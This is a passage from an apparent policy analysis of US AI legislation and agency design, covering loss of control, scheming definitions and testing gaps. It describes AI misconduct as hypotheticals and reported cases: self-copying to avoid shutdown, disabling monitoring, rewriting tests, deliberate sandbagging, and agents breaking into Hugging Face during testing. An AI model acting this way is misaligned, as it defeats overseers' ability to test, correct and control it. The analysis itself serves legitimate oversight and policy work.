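On October 1 Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. It would apply to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them, according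 to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

At the hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had pointed out that existing law might not be enough, because prosecutors in hacking cases may have to prove intent, a standard Congress wrote for human offenders. Hawley and Murphy's bill would make recklessness, or a failure to take precautions, sufficient in the cases it covers. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful.

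Liability had also been a pillar of the 2023 framework, so Hawley was reviving an idea that S. 2938 had dropped. His distrust of the industry helps explain why liability appealed to him. AI executives were by then asking for regulation, but Hawley accused them of also wanting an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. His answer, MeriTalk reported, was "No, no, no." A company that helps write its regulator's rules may be able to soften them, but it has less influence over a jury. Blumenthal had made much the same argument for lawsuits in 2023.

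At the hearing, Hawley declined to judge whether AI threatens humanity's existence, a question that S. 2938 would have the Energy Department investigate. Liability is a poor tool for that kind of danger because it makes a company pay afterward, and no company could pay for a pandemic. A company that expects any real catastrophe to bankrupt it also has less reason to spend money on making one slightly less likely.

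The two bills could work together, though. Under S. 2938, the department would have to give a developer a written report on the risks its tests had evaluated. If the report showed that an agent could break into hospital computers, the developer could hardly claim later that it had no reason to know. Ignoring the result would be legally dangerous, even though releasing the agent would remain lawful. But the tests are classified, so prosecutors and victims might have trouble using the report in court.

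### Related bills and the position in December 2026

No House member appears to have introduced a bill matching S. 2938. The most similar House bill is H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act*, which Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) introduced in July 2026. It would also create a seven-year evaluation program at the Energy Department with annual reports to Congress, but only for nuclear risks.

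The ATOMIC Act covers only companies that have invested at least $2 billion in developing AI in the past five years, and it includes protections for trade secrets, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. An investment threshold can cover a dangerous model that took less computing power to train if a rich company built it, but would miss the same model from a small company. The bill's narrower focus on nuclear risk should make the tests easier to design, since the department's laboratories already know what a nuclear weapon requires and would not have to forecast the labor market.

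As of December 2026, S. 2938 still appears to be in the Commerce Committee without a markup. It will expire when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, as will the ATOMIC Act and Hawley's liability bill if they are not enacted by then.

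## An independent body, Commerce or Energy: what the choice of agency changes

Hawley and Blumenthal chose an independent body in 2023 and the Energy Department in 2025, while Romney's group settled on Commerce. Romney, Reed, Moran and King had considered several options in April 2024, in a letter to four senators who were working on a framework for AI legislation: Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The letter, which the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published, lists four possible homes for the oversight of extreme risks:

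- a new interagency body modeled on CFIUS, which would use experts from several agencies and keep those agencies coordinated;
- the Commerce Department, which could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export-control office;
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has expertise in high-performance computing and long experience with classified information;
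- a new agency, because frontier models pose novel risks that don't fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The senators described each option's advantages but gave no drawbacks and did not rank the options. Under every option, they wanted weapons and security specialists, possibly on loan from other agencies, alongside skilled AI scientists and engineers.

Their framework would have given the chosen body more power than their bill proposed eight months later. A developer would have had to notify the body before starting a training run and get a license before releasing the model. The body might license a low-risk model for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. In S. 5616, the sponsors replaced the license with a veto and chose Commerce. They proposed a separate office there instead of giving the job to NIST or the export-control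 bureau, and borrowed from the CFIUS option by having eight other agencies lend it staff.

### An independent body after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An independent body in the United States is usually a commission whose members serve fixed terms. In 2023 Congress could still bar the president from removing such members except "for cause", which meant misconduct or neglect, not a disagreement over policy. The Supreme Court had upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

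That protection ended for most regulators on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided a lawsuit by Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, whom President Trump had fired from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court held, six to three, that the FTC's for-cause protection violates the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *The End of the Independent Agency*, describes the ruling as covering the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. An AI licensing body would almost certainly fall in this group, since it would grant licenses and audit companies. A president could therefore fire its members for refusing to license a favored company or for licensing one the president disliked.

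Congress might try to model an AI regulator on the Federal Reserve. Chief Justice John Roberts named the Fed, along with the federal courts, as an example of an office without executive power, but did not include agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A body that punishes AI companies for breaking rules looks much more like the employment commission than a central bank. The Court also ruled that day that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when Trump fired her. But that decision was narrow, as Bomboy (2026) noted in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, so it offers little help to the designers of an AI regulator.

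Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but that it "may not foist those agencies upon the President", in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. A laboratory that tested AI models and reported to Congress might qualify. It could help senators judge whether AI systems are likely to escape human control, one of the tasks in S. 2938. It probably could not fine a company that refused to take part.

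Rules on party balance also offer less protection than they used to. The advocacy group ControlAI has suggested moving the AI Safety Institute out of Commerce and putting it under a commission like the Securities and Exchange Commission, split roughly evenly between the two parties. A president can now fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Michigan Public reported that Trump had already fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products.

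The ruling does not affect a commission's independence from industry. A commission that only regulates AI has no exports to promote and no AI models of its own to build. The 2023 framework's conflict-of-interest rules would also help, although Congress could write the same rules for an office inside Commerce.

A single-purpose agency would take longer to start work because it has to set up its own legal staff, offices and payroll, while an office inside a department can use the department's from the first day. If the new agency is a commission, the president must also nominate several members, and the Senate must confirm enough of them, before it can vote on its first rule. A president who opposes the law can therefore delay it by not nominating anyone. The 2023 framework contains no budget or timetable, so it leaves open how long companies would wait for a body that could license them.

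### The Commerce Department

Commerce could start sooner because it already does related work. NIST's AI center, now CAISI, has testing agreements with developers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive technologies companies may sell abroad. S. 5616 uses the bureau's export-control categories to define the chips that sellers would have to track.

Commerce can also use export controls to block access to a model. It did so temporarily with new Anthropic models around June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department can therefore act against a leading developer without an AI safety law. But export controls are a poor substitute for such a law, because Congress designed them to keep technology from foreign buyers, and they don't specify which safety tests a model must pass.

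The main objection to Commerce is its mission of promoting American business. The Commerce Secretary would be responsible both for helping AI companies sell their products and for banning the dangerous ones. These duties agree in the long run, because a disaster would hurt sales, but in the short run a ban means losing certain sales to prevent a disaster that might not happen. Lutnick's instructions to CAISI show the same conflict on a small scale. The center is supposed to look for national security risks in American models and also oppose foreign rules that burden the companies that make them.

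Companies show NIST their models partly because it cannot punish them, so giving it the power to fine them could end that cooperation. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by keeping measurement and enforcement separate. Under S. 5616, the new office makes the decisions with advice from NIST's institute. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029, ten times the figure in Obernolte's 2024 bill. CAISI's guidelines and standards would remain voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

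This separation also weakens the argument for choosing Commerce because NIST is there. If NIST only gives advice, it can advise an Energy Department program or an independent commission as well as it can advise another Commerce office.

### The Energy Department

The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill released by Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, is the best guide to the role Energy could have taken on. According to its findings, the department has 17 national laboratories and more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration runs classified computers to maintain the country's nuclear weapons and holds the leading data on them. No other civilian agency could easily reproduce these resources.

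The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, with each year's amount 48 times the $50 million in S. 5616. The department would have used the money to build computers, collect training data, set up at least eight research centers and train at least 500 new researchers.

The bill also included a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, which Energy would have run in consultation with the Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The program had to classify the risks, including whether an AI system could:

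- produce information that the government would classify;
- help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or malicious software;
- deceive a human operator;
- act on its own in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The tests in S. 5616 omit deception and autonomous action, while the Department of Energy AI Act placed no duties on private developers. It told the department to seek partnerships with them, so a company could have refused to have its model examined. It also reserved money for the research centers and for education but none for the risk program. S. 2938 would force developers to take part but authorizes no money. Congress would have needed something like the Department of Energy AI Act and S. 2938 together to get a well-funded laboratory with power over the companies.

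The 2024 bill also shows Energy's conflict of interest. It would have directed the department to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" for science and national security, with the risk program as part of that effort. If Congress had later added S. 2938, developers would have had to give their code and weights to a department that was building models itself. Even if nobody copied anything, officials who wanted companies as research partners might hesitate to write a damning report about them.

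Congress has dealt with the conflict between promoting and regulating a technology before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power, and critics complained that it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was Graham's model for AI in 2023. Most of the rest, including the promotional role, eventually became part of the Energy Department, so putting AI oversight there would combine the two jobs again.

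Energy also has little experience of regulating software. Among other things, it sets efficiency standards for household appliances, which, unlike AI models, do not gain new abilities through updates. But its experts would know more about many of the dangers than almost anyone else in government. The 2024 letter from Romney's group quotes Rick Stevens of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, who had told senators that a small group with powerful AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat.

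### Who can see the classified evidence

The choice of agency matters most when the evidence is secret, as it is in tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. A model might assemble a secret from public information without anyone at the AI company noticing. The Department of Energy already has secure computers for running these tests and staff who could recognize such a secret.

Under S. 5616, the review office at Commerce would have to borrow experts from other agencies, including Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). One good physicist might be enough for a single model, but the lending agency can choose whom to send, and the office could struggle if it had to review several models at once. The bill contains no rules on classified information, so if the reason for a ban is secret, the explanation sent to the company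 might be too vague to help it fix its model.

An independent body would start from the weakest position, with no classified computers and no staff with clearances. It could obtain both, but that would add to the delay in setting it up.

The intelligence agencies would have the least trouble with secrecy, but ControlAI advises against putting the AI Safety Institute there or in the Defense Department. Legal limits on how those agencies deal with Americans would make it hard for the institute to work with American companies. This objection applies to the American AI Security Act of November 2026, which would have the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, examine models before release.

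### Who can overrule the regulator

On an appeal under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce can change the Under Secretary's decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". If the office banned a model that was central to an export deal the Secretary had spent a year negotiating, the Secretary could lift the ban without finding any mistake in the office's analysis.

A company can appeal a ban, but nobody can appeal a decision to allow a model. The public might not learn that a ban was reversed, because the bill requires only a yearly report to Congress with statistics on the reviews and their outcomes.

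S. 2938 does not let the Secretary of Energy forbid a release, so there would be fewer decisions to overrule at Energy. Political pressure would more likely affect the wording of the test reports, which are even harder for outsiders to check.

An independent commission has an advantage here even after *Slaughter*. The president can fire its members, but a firing is public and somebody has to answer questions about it, while changing a subordinate's decision inside a department can attract much less attention.

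### Commerce and Homeland Security in the bills of 2026

On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would give emergency powers over AI to two different departments. Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would give them to Commerce. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules, receive reports of serious incidents, and license private organizations to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The private organizations would have to show they are independent of the AI industry. Commerce would therefore need fewer expert testers of its own, but it would have to be good at judging tests done by others.

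The power to stop a model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce. It would apply to an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The process would have three stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close.
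2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary used all 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

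Unlike the ban in S. 5616, an order could stop a company from developing a model or using it internally. Violating the order could cost the company $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The Under Secretary could not block an emergency order, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and only has to consult them. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company might be shut down for over a month during which it could otherwise complain only to the department.

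A Secretary with classified evidence of a plot might have to leave it out of the case or reveal it to people without clearances. At the hearing, the department must give the developer all the information behind the order, and the clause makes no exception for classified material. Congress, by contrast, can receive a classified annex.

The bill's emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but could still use them for others. The president would keep the power to fire the Secretary.

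The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would have to be able to shut down their own systems, and the Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to switch off. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not get its own switch or direct access to company servers.

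Homeland Security's cyber agency is a sensible choice to handle an AI system that is attacking computer networks, because it already responds to such attacks. It would be less useful against biological weapons. The order would also come after an incident, whereas the Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act could act on a risk before an incident occurred.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
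|---|---|---|
| Framework of 2023 | An independent body | Not specified |
| S. 5616 (2024) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce, if the company appeals |
| S. 2938 (2025) | The Energy Secretary, with no power to forbid a release | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary after a hearing; a federal court once the order is final |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary, if the company petitions within 48 hours; a federal appeals court |

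The two 2026 bills would not work well together as written. The FRONTIER Act bars any other emergency restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing it expressly refers to the Act's procedure, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not do. If Congress passed both and Homeland Security ordered a company to shut down a system, the company could argue that only Commerce had that power. The system might still be running when the argument reached a court.

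The bills also differ on which department would receive incident reports. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have 15 days to report an incident to Homeland Security. Another Moran bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have developers report dangerous activity to Commerce within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce could pass the reports on to intelligence agencies and law enforcement.

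## How each proposal treats loss of control

Of the four kinds of proposal, only S. 2938 mentions loss of control by name. Under the others, an agency might still find the problem while testing for something else or reading a company's incident report.

| | Framework of 2023 | AI Safety Institute bills of 2024 | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control | No | No | No | Yes |
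| Defines it | No | No | No | Yes, in seven parts |
| Requires tests for it | Not specifically | No | Only where it is also a CBRN or cyber risk | Yes |
| Requires developers to report it | Perhaps, as an "adverse incident" | No | No | Only if the Energy Department asks |
| Lets the agency act on it | Unclear | No | It can forbid a release, but only because of a CBRN or cyber risk | It can report and advise |

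### Incident reports under the 2023 framework

The framework's best tool against loss of control is its requirement to report adverse incidents. But the one-page text doesn't define an incident or explain which ones are significant enough for the public database.

A statute that copied the framework's wording would leave room for a company to call a near miss a test result instead of an incident. For example, a model under test could try to copy its own weights to an outside server, and the developer's firewall could block the attempt before anyone was harmed. Blumenthal probably wanted to hear about near misses like this, since he asked the witnesses in July 2023 about a company that discovers an alarming failure.

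The framework also doesn't specify who receives the reports. Under a literal reading, a program in which employees report problems to their own managers would be enough, although the senators presumably meant reports to the oversight body. Companies also can't report problems they haven't noticed, such as a model successfully deceiving them. The framework would give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate a model's performance, and they might find problems the company missed.

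The framework goes further than the later bills on reporting. Its reporting duty applies to companies that develop sophisticated models, whether or not they have released them, so a company could have to report a serious failure inside its own laboratory. Neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 requires a developer to report such a failure on its own initiative.

### The AI Safety Institute bills

Neither of the two 2024 codification bills mentions loss of control. Their definitions of red-teaming come closest. In H.R. 9497, Obernolte's House bill, red-teaming includes the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which could cover a model that resists its operators. Cantwell's Senate bill, S. 4178, originally used the same phrase, but the committee's substitute shortened the definition to "structured adversarial testing efforts", which doesn't specify what testers should look for.

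The Senate bill would let officials add to its list of testing priorities, so they could include deception without new legislation. It would also let the government hold prize competitions on "safety and controls" for AI and on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behavior. That research might one day reveal a model's hidden aims. But these topics are optional, and the bill lists them among many others, such as detecting fentanyl at the border.

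The House bill mostly describes risks that people create. It refers to safety risks from the "use and misuse" of AI and to scenarios in which someone could deploy a system harmfully. Its instruction to study risks over several timescales would allow the director to include loss of control, but a director who wasn't interested could ignore it.

The Future of Life Institute thought that relying on voluntary cooperation would limit what either body could achieve. This is probably a bigger problem for loss of control than for weapons. A company has a good reason to ask the government whether a model is revealing nuclear secrets, because its own staff may be unable to tell. It has less reason to volunteer that a model has acted against its engineers' instructions, because this is embarrassing and the engineers may understand it better than the government does.

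A later bill, H.R. 9363, comes a little closer to addressing loss of control. It would also write CAISI into law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered the bill and adopted an amendment from Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that would have CAISI assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. If such systems design their own successors, people have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong. The assessment would not itself stop any particular system.

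### The CBRN and cyber limit in S. 5616

S. 5616 restricts the review office to CBRN and cyber risks at each stage of its work:

- the red-teaming standards for developers may cover only methods of reducing these risks;
- the office may not require companies to use its evaluation to test for any other risk;
- the Under Secretary may forbid a release only if the model poses one of these risks to national security.

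The bill's findings are about terrorists, hostile states and other "bad actors" who might misuse AI. They do not mention an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

If a developer's own experiments showed that a model ignored a shutdown command in 30 of 100 trials, the office could not forbid the model's release because of that result unless the failure also created a CBRN or cyber risk. The office also could not have required the experiments solely to test whether the model obeys shutdown commands.

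The office could discuss the result in its study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks". The first study would be due within three years of enactment, and later ones at least every two years. If the bill had become law on the day Romney introduced it, the first study might not have reached Congress until December 2027. Loss of control was already a known risk when the bill was introduced, since Russell had described it to senators in 2023.

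A cyber test could indirectly catch some control failures, because a model needs many of the same skills to escape from a company's computers as to help a criminal break into someone else's. If the test showed that a model could enter a protected server, copy a large file and hide the evidence, its developer should worry about both dangers.

The test could also catch a control failure directly. An agent asked to find a mistake in a spreadsheet, for example, might break into another computer to get the answer. The office could take that attack into account as a cyber risk, even though nobody asked the agent to attack anything.

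But a model could fail to obey its developer and still pass. The office would judge whether the company had enough safeguards against dangerous outputs, and the company might satisfy it by training the model to refuse requests from hackers and by screening customers. Those measures would do little to stop a model that starts an attack without being asked. The baseline measures what a person could do without a frontier model, so the office would also have to decide how to apply it to a model acting without human help.

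Many control failures involve no hacking. An agent with permission to manage a company's files could delete the record of its own mistakes. A research model could falsify the results of a safety experiment its developer asked it to run. Both actions may be serious, but it would be hard to classify either as a cyber risk to national security.

The bill's rules for protecting model weights might help more than the test. They are meant to stop spies and thieves, but a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold a model works the same way if the model itself is sending the data.

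### The seven-part definition in S. 2938

When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, they described its testing program in a memo as covering dangers "such as loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries", according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of seven things, some of which fall far short of the catastrophe the phrase suggests. The table paraphrases all seven and adds examples.

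| Part | What the system does | A minor example | A serious example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot told to answer in French answers in English | An agent told to leave a hospital's backups alone deletes them |
| B | Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | A chatbot swears despite a ban on swearing | A model explains how to make a nerve agent despite its developer's ban |
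| C | Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorization | A coding agent gives itself an extra minute to finish a task | An agent removes the block that keeps it off the internet |
| D | Operates beyond its intended scope | A shop's chatbot helps a child with homework | An agent under test attacks another company |
| E | Pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend | A game-playing program collects points instead of finishing the race | A research model sabotages work that would change its aims |
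| F | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent turns off a log that slows it down | An agent copies itself elsewhere to avoid shutdown |
| G | Otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity | None | A system causes a disaster that nobody foresaw |

Only part G mentions harm to humanity. The other six have no minimum level of harm, so ordinary software failures can qualify.

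Part A can count a safety feature as a loss of control. The bill refers to "designers or operators", which can be different companies with different aims. For example, a business that rents a model might instruct it to write a computer virus, and the model might refuse because its developer trained it to. The model would then have behaved contrary to its operator's instruction while doing what its designer intended.

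Part B does not clearly separate loss of control from misuse. If a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the model has deviated from its developer's rules, but the danger comes from the user, whether or not the model has aims of its own. Part B also depends on what rules the developer has written, because the model breaks no rule if the developer never prohibited the answer.

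Part C is narrower because it covers only a system that changes its rules or constraints without authorization. Part D depends on what people intended, which they may never have written down. It applies equally to the homework chatbot and the attack on another company.

Part E comes closest to what researchers mean by misalignment. It is hard to prove because testers can observe what a model does but not what it is trying to achieve. A coding model might rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program, either because it was aiming for a passing score or because it misunderstood the request. To find out which, testers could vary the task, for example by making the test impossible to edit and seeing whether the model looks for another way to cheat.

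Part F describes loss of control most clearly, because people would rely on oversight and shutdown to correct any other failure. The word "subverts" probably excludes a program that fails to shut down because it has crashed.

The word "otherwise" in part G could support a narrower definition by implying that the first six parts are also examples of unpredictable behavior that harms humanity. A court might accept that reading to avoid absurd results, but the more natural reading is that part G covers whatever the other parts miss. Part G is also limited to *unpredictable* behavior, so a disaster that testers had correctly predicted would have to fit one of the other parts.

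The bill's general definition of AI covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". A developer could argue that this excludes systems pursuing objectives of their own, which are the systems part E describes. A court would almost certainly reject this argument, because people gave the system objectives when they built it.

### The definition of scheming

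S. 2938 lists scheming as a separate kind of adverse AI incident. The bill defines scheming as behavior by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

Scheming and loss of control overlap but are not the same. An agent that openly refuses to shut down is not deceiving anyone, so it falls only under loss of control. A model that secretly underperforms on a test is scheming, and it may also fall under loss of control if it was told to do its best. The definition of scheming covers only deception of designers or operators, so a sales chatbot that follows its operator's instructions to mislead customers would not count.

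The Energy Department's testers did not design the model, so they would have to qualify as operators, which they probably would while running it. If a developer deliberately trained a model to perform badly for the government, however, the company would be doing the deceiving. The bill has no specific penalty for giving the department a misleading version of a model, though the department could argue that the developer had not really participated.

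The bill's definition of scheming resembles the one used in research. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), a paper by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes scheming as a model covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Under the bill's definition, deception is enough without a misaligned goal. That makes scheming easier to show, although testers would still have to distinguish deliberate falsehoods from the many errors models make.

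### A broad definition for testing, a narrower one for penalties

Researchers often reserve "loss of control" for failures that are much harder to undo. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The swearing chatbot does not meet this definition, because its operator can switch it off. S. 2938 leaves out the condition about regaining control, even though failures are far less dangerous when people can quickly correct them.

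*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) proposes grading cases by severity and duration, from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. S. 2938 puts all of these into one category.

The bill's broad definition makes sense for a program that collects data. The bill does not fine developers for their models' misbehavior, so the definition adds little burden beyond the time their staff spend on the tests. A definition that required serious harm would also leave out some of the most useful evidence, such as an agent trying to disable its monitoring in a closed test, where it harms nobody. For the same reason, the bill sensibly counts attempts as incidents.

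Nobody yet knows which small failures predict large ones, so recording too much is a smaller mistake at this stage than recording too little. Hawley wanted Congress and the public to be "better informed about potential risks", FedScoop reported. In its analysis *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, welcomed the "situational awareness" the program would give the government and found only a handful of small problems with the bill.

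But even a testing program can mislead if it counts trivial failures together with serious ones. For example, one model might deviate from its instructions in 400 of 10,000 tasks, always by using the wrong format, while a second deviates in only 50 but turns off its monitoring in five of those. The first model's rate of loss-of-control scenarios would be 4 percent and the second's 0.5 percent, so the first would look eight times worse. To avoid this, the department would need to report the kinds of failure separately, which the bill allows.

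The same definition would be a bad basis for punishing developers. Every large model sometimes ignores an instruction, so every developer would be in violation and officials could choose which ones to pursue. Part B would also penalize caution, because a developer that gave its model a thousand safety rules would have many more chances to break the law than one that gave it ten. The more cautious developer's lawyers might advise it to delete some of them.

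A law with penalties would also need to account for how much harm a failure could do, how hard it would be to stop, and whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions. The thresholds for death, injury and damage in the FRONTIER Act's emergency order address the first. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary would recommend standards and licensing requirements for a permanent law, and Congress might be tempted to reuse a definition it had already passed.

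All seven parts of the definition describe an AI system that departs from what people want or expect. The definition also misses the more gradual danger that people might hand over so many decisions to obedient systems that they could no longer take them back. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* discusses this danger as well. The bill's testers might find no deviation to record in such a case, although the department might raise the problem in its advice to Congress.

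### A model that helps a person make a pathogen

Misuse is the easiest case for most of the proposals. An example is a developer about to release a model that can guide someone with some laboratory training through making a dangerous virus.

The 2023 framework would let the developer release the model regardless of its own test results. If someone later used the model to cause an outbreak, the developer would probably have to report the incident, and victims could sue. The codification bills would let the developer decline any government testing of the model.

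S. 5616 is the only one of the four that clearly lets an official stop the release because the model is dangerous.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test the model and tell the developer the results, but could not forbid the release. The bill's definition of weaponization is also narrow, covering only foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the United States government. A lone American who wanted to infect a neighbor might not qualify. If the model had broken its developer's rules, the department could still record the case under part B of the loss-of-control definition, but that would misclassify a clear example of misuse as loss of control. The department would presumably test for biological weapons anyway, because foreign terrorists could use the same instructions.

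### A model that hides its abilities

The same model might also recognize a test and deliberately give the testers poor advice. In Apollo Research's 2024 experiments, several models did badly on arithmetic on purpose after reading that a high score would lead to some of their knowledge being removed. A model that did this in a weapons test could make a dangerous release look safe.

The framework would not help much. The developer would run its tests, believe the results and truthfully record that it had found no serious problem. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had a testing program would confirm that it did.

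The codification bills would have helped mainly by improving the tests. The Senate bill would have had the AI Safety Institute check how well existing evaluations work, and the House bill would have supported research into measuring AI safety. Either could have led to better methods for detecting a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. Other countries' institutes could have used these methods too, but neither bill would have required developers to adopt them.

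Under S. 5616, the deception could defeat the whole review. In the earlier example, the model raised people's success rate in planning the production of a pathogen from 5 percent to 25 percent. If the model hid this ability during the test, perhaps only three of the 40 people using it would succeed, a rate of 7.5 percent. The office might then decide that the model added little risk, and the office would have no clear way to reopen the case after release.

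The office could try to design a better test that prevents a model from hiding its abilities. A company might object that S. 5616 forbids the office to require tests for deception, because deception is not a CBRN or cyber risk. The objection is weak when the model may be hiding knowledge of biology, because checking that the test shows its full ability is then part of measuring the biological risk. The objection would succeed if the office wanted to test for a hidden tendency to avoid shutdown that had no connection to CBRN or cyber risk.

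S. 2938 best handles a model that hides what it knows during tests. It names this kind of scheming and lets the department ask for the model's weights. With the weights, testers could briefly train the model on correct answers to similar questions. A model that already had the knowledge would probably improve much faster than one that had to learn it. Testers could also study the model's internal calculations for signs that it had recognized a test. Neither method is certain to work, and a developer could still release the model after receiving a report of scheming. But the Secretary's plan for Congress must analyze the scheming that testers find, along with any ability of models to copy themselves or automate AI development, so lawmakers would hear about the problem in general terms.

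### The break-in at Hugging Face

The third case is a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI mainly blamed an internal research model, so most of the points at which the law can usually check a product before release had not yet come.

The 2023 framework would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because an outside company had suffered harm. The incident would probably have been significant enough to include in the public database. A statute might also have given a company such as Hugging Face the framework's right to sue. The framework is weaker on prevention. It requires developers to test models before deployment but sets no rules for testing them safely, and in this case the harm happened during a test.

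Under the codification bills, OpenAI would have had no duty to report anything. Under the Senate bill, if OpenAI had volunteered its records and marked them confidential, the AI Safety Institute could not have shown them to the government's cyber defenders. Under the House bill, no agency could have used the information OpenAI shared to regulate it. If OpenAI had submitted the model, the Senate bill's tests of autonomous cyberattacks might have revealed the agents' skill beforehand. A test showing that a model can attack a network does not show that it will do so without permission, although the result should make a developer more careful.

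S. 5616 would not have required a review, because OpenAI was not seeking to release the model. But the bill's red-teaming standards would apply during development and could cover ways to reduce cyber risks, so the office could have required companies to isolate agents before testing their hacking skills. That rule might have prevented the break-in, or at least exposed OpenAI to a fine for violating it. It would have applied only if the model exceeded the compute threshold and a court treated an unreleased model as one "accessible to users". Even then, OpenAI would have had to report on how it followed the standards, but not specifically on the attack.

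Under S. 2938, the break-in would almost certainly count as a loss-of-control scenario. The agents went beyond the scope of their test (part D) and probably also broke rules (part B). An advantage of the bill's broad definition is that applying these parts doesn't require knowing the agents' goals. If the bill covered the model, the Energy Department could have demanded the information it needed to understand what went wrong, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

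Mandatory government testing would also carry a risk of loss of control. Under S. 2938, the department's red teams would have to push the most capable models hard to elicit harmful behavior. The bill requires the program to recommend containment methods but sets no containment standard for the department's own laboratories, which would need to be at least as careful as the department wants companies to be.

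### Models that stay inside the company

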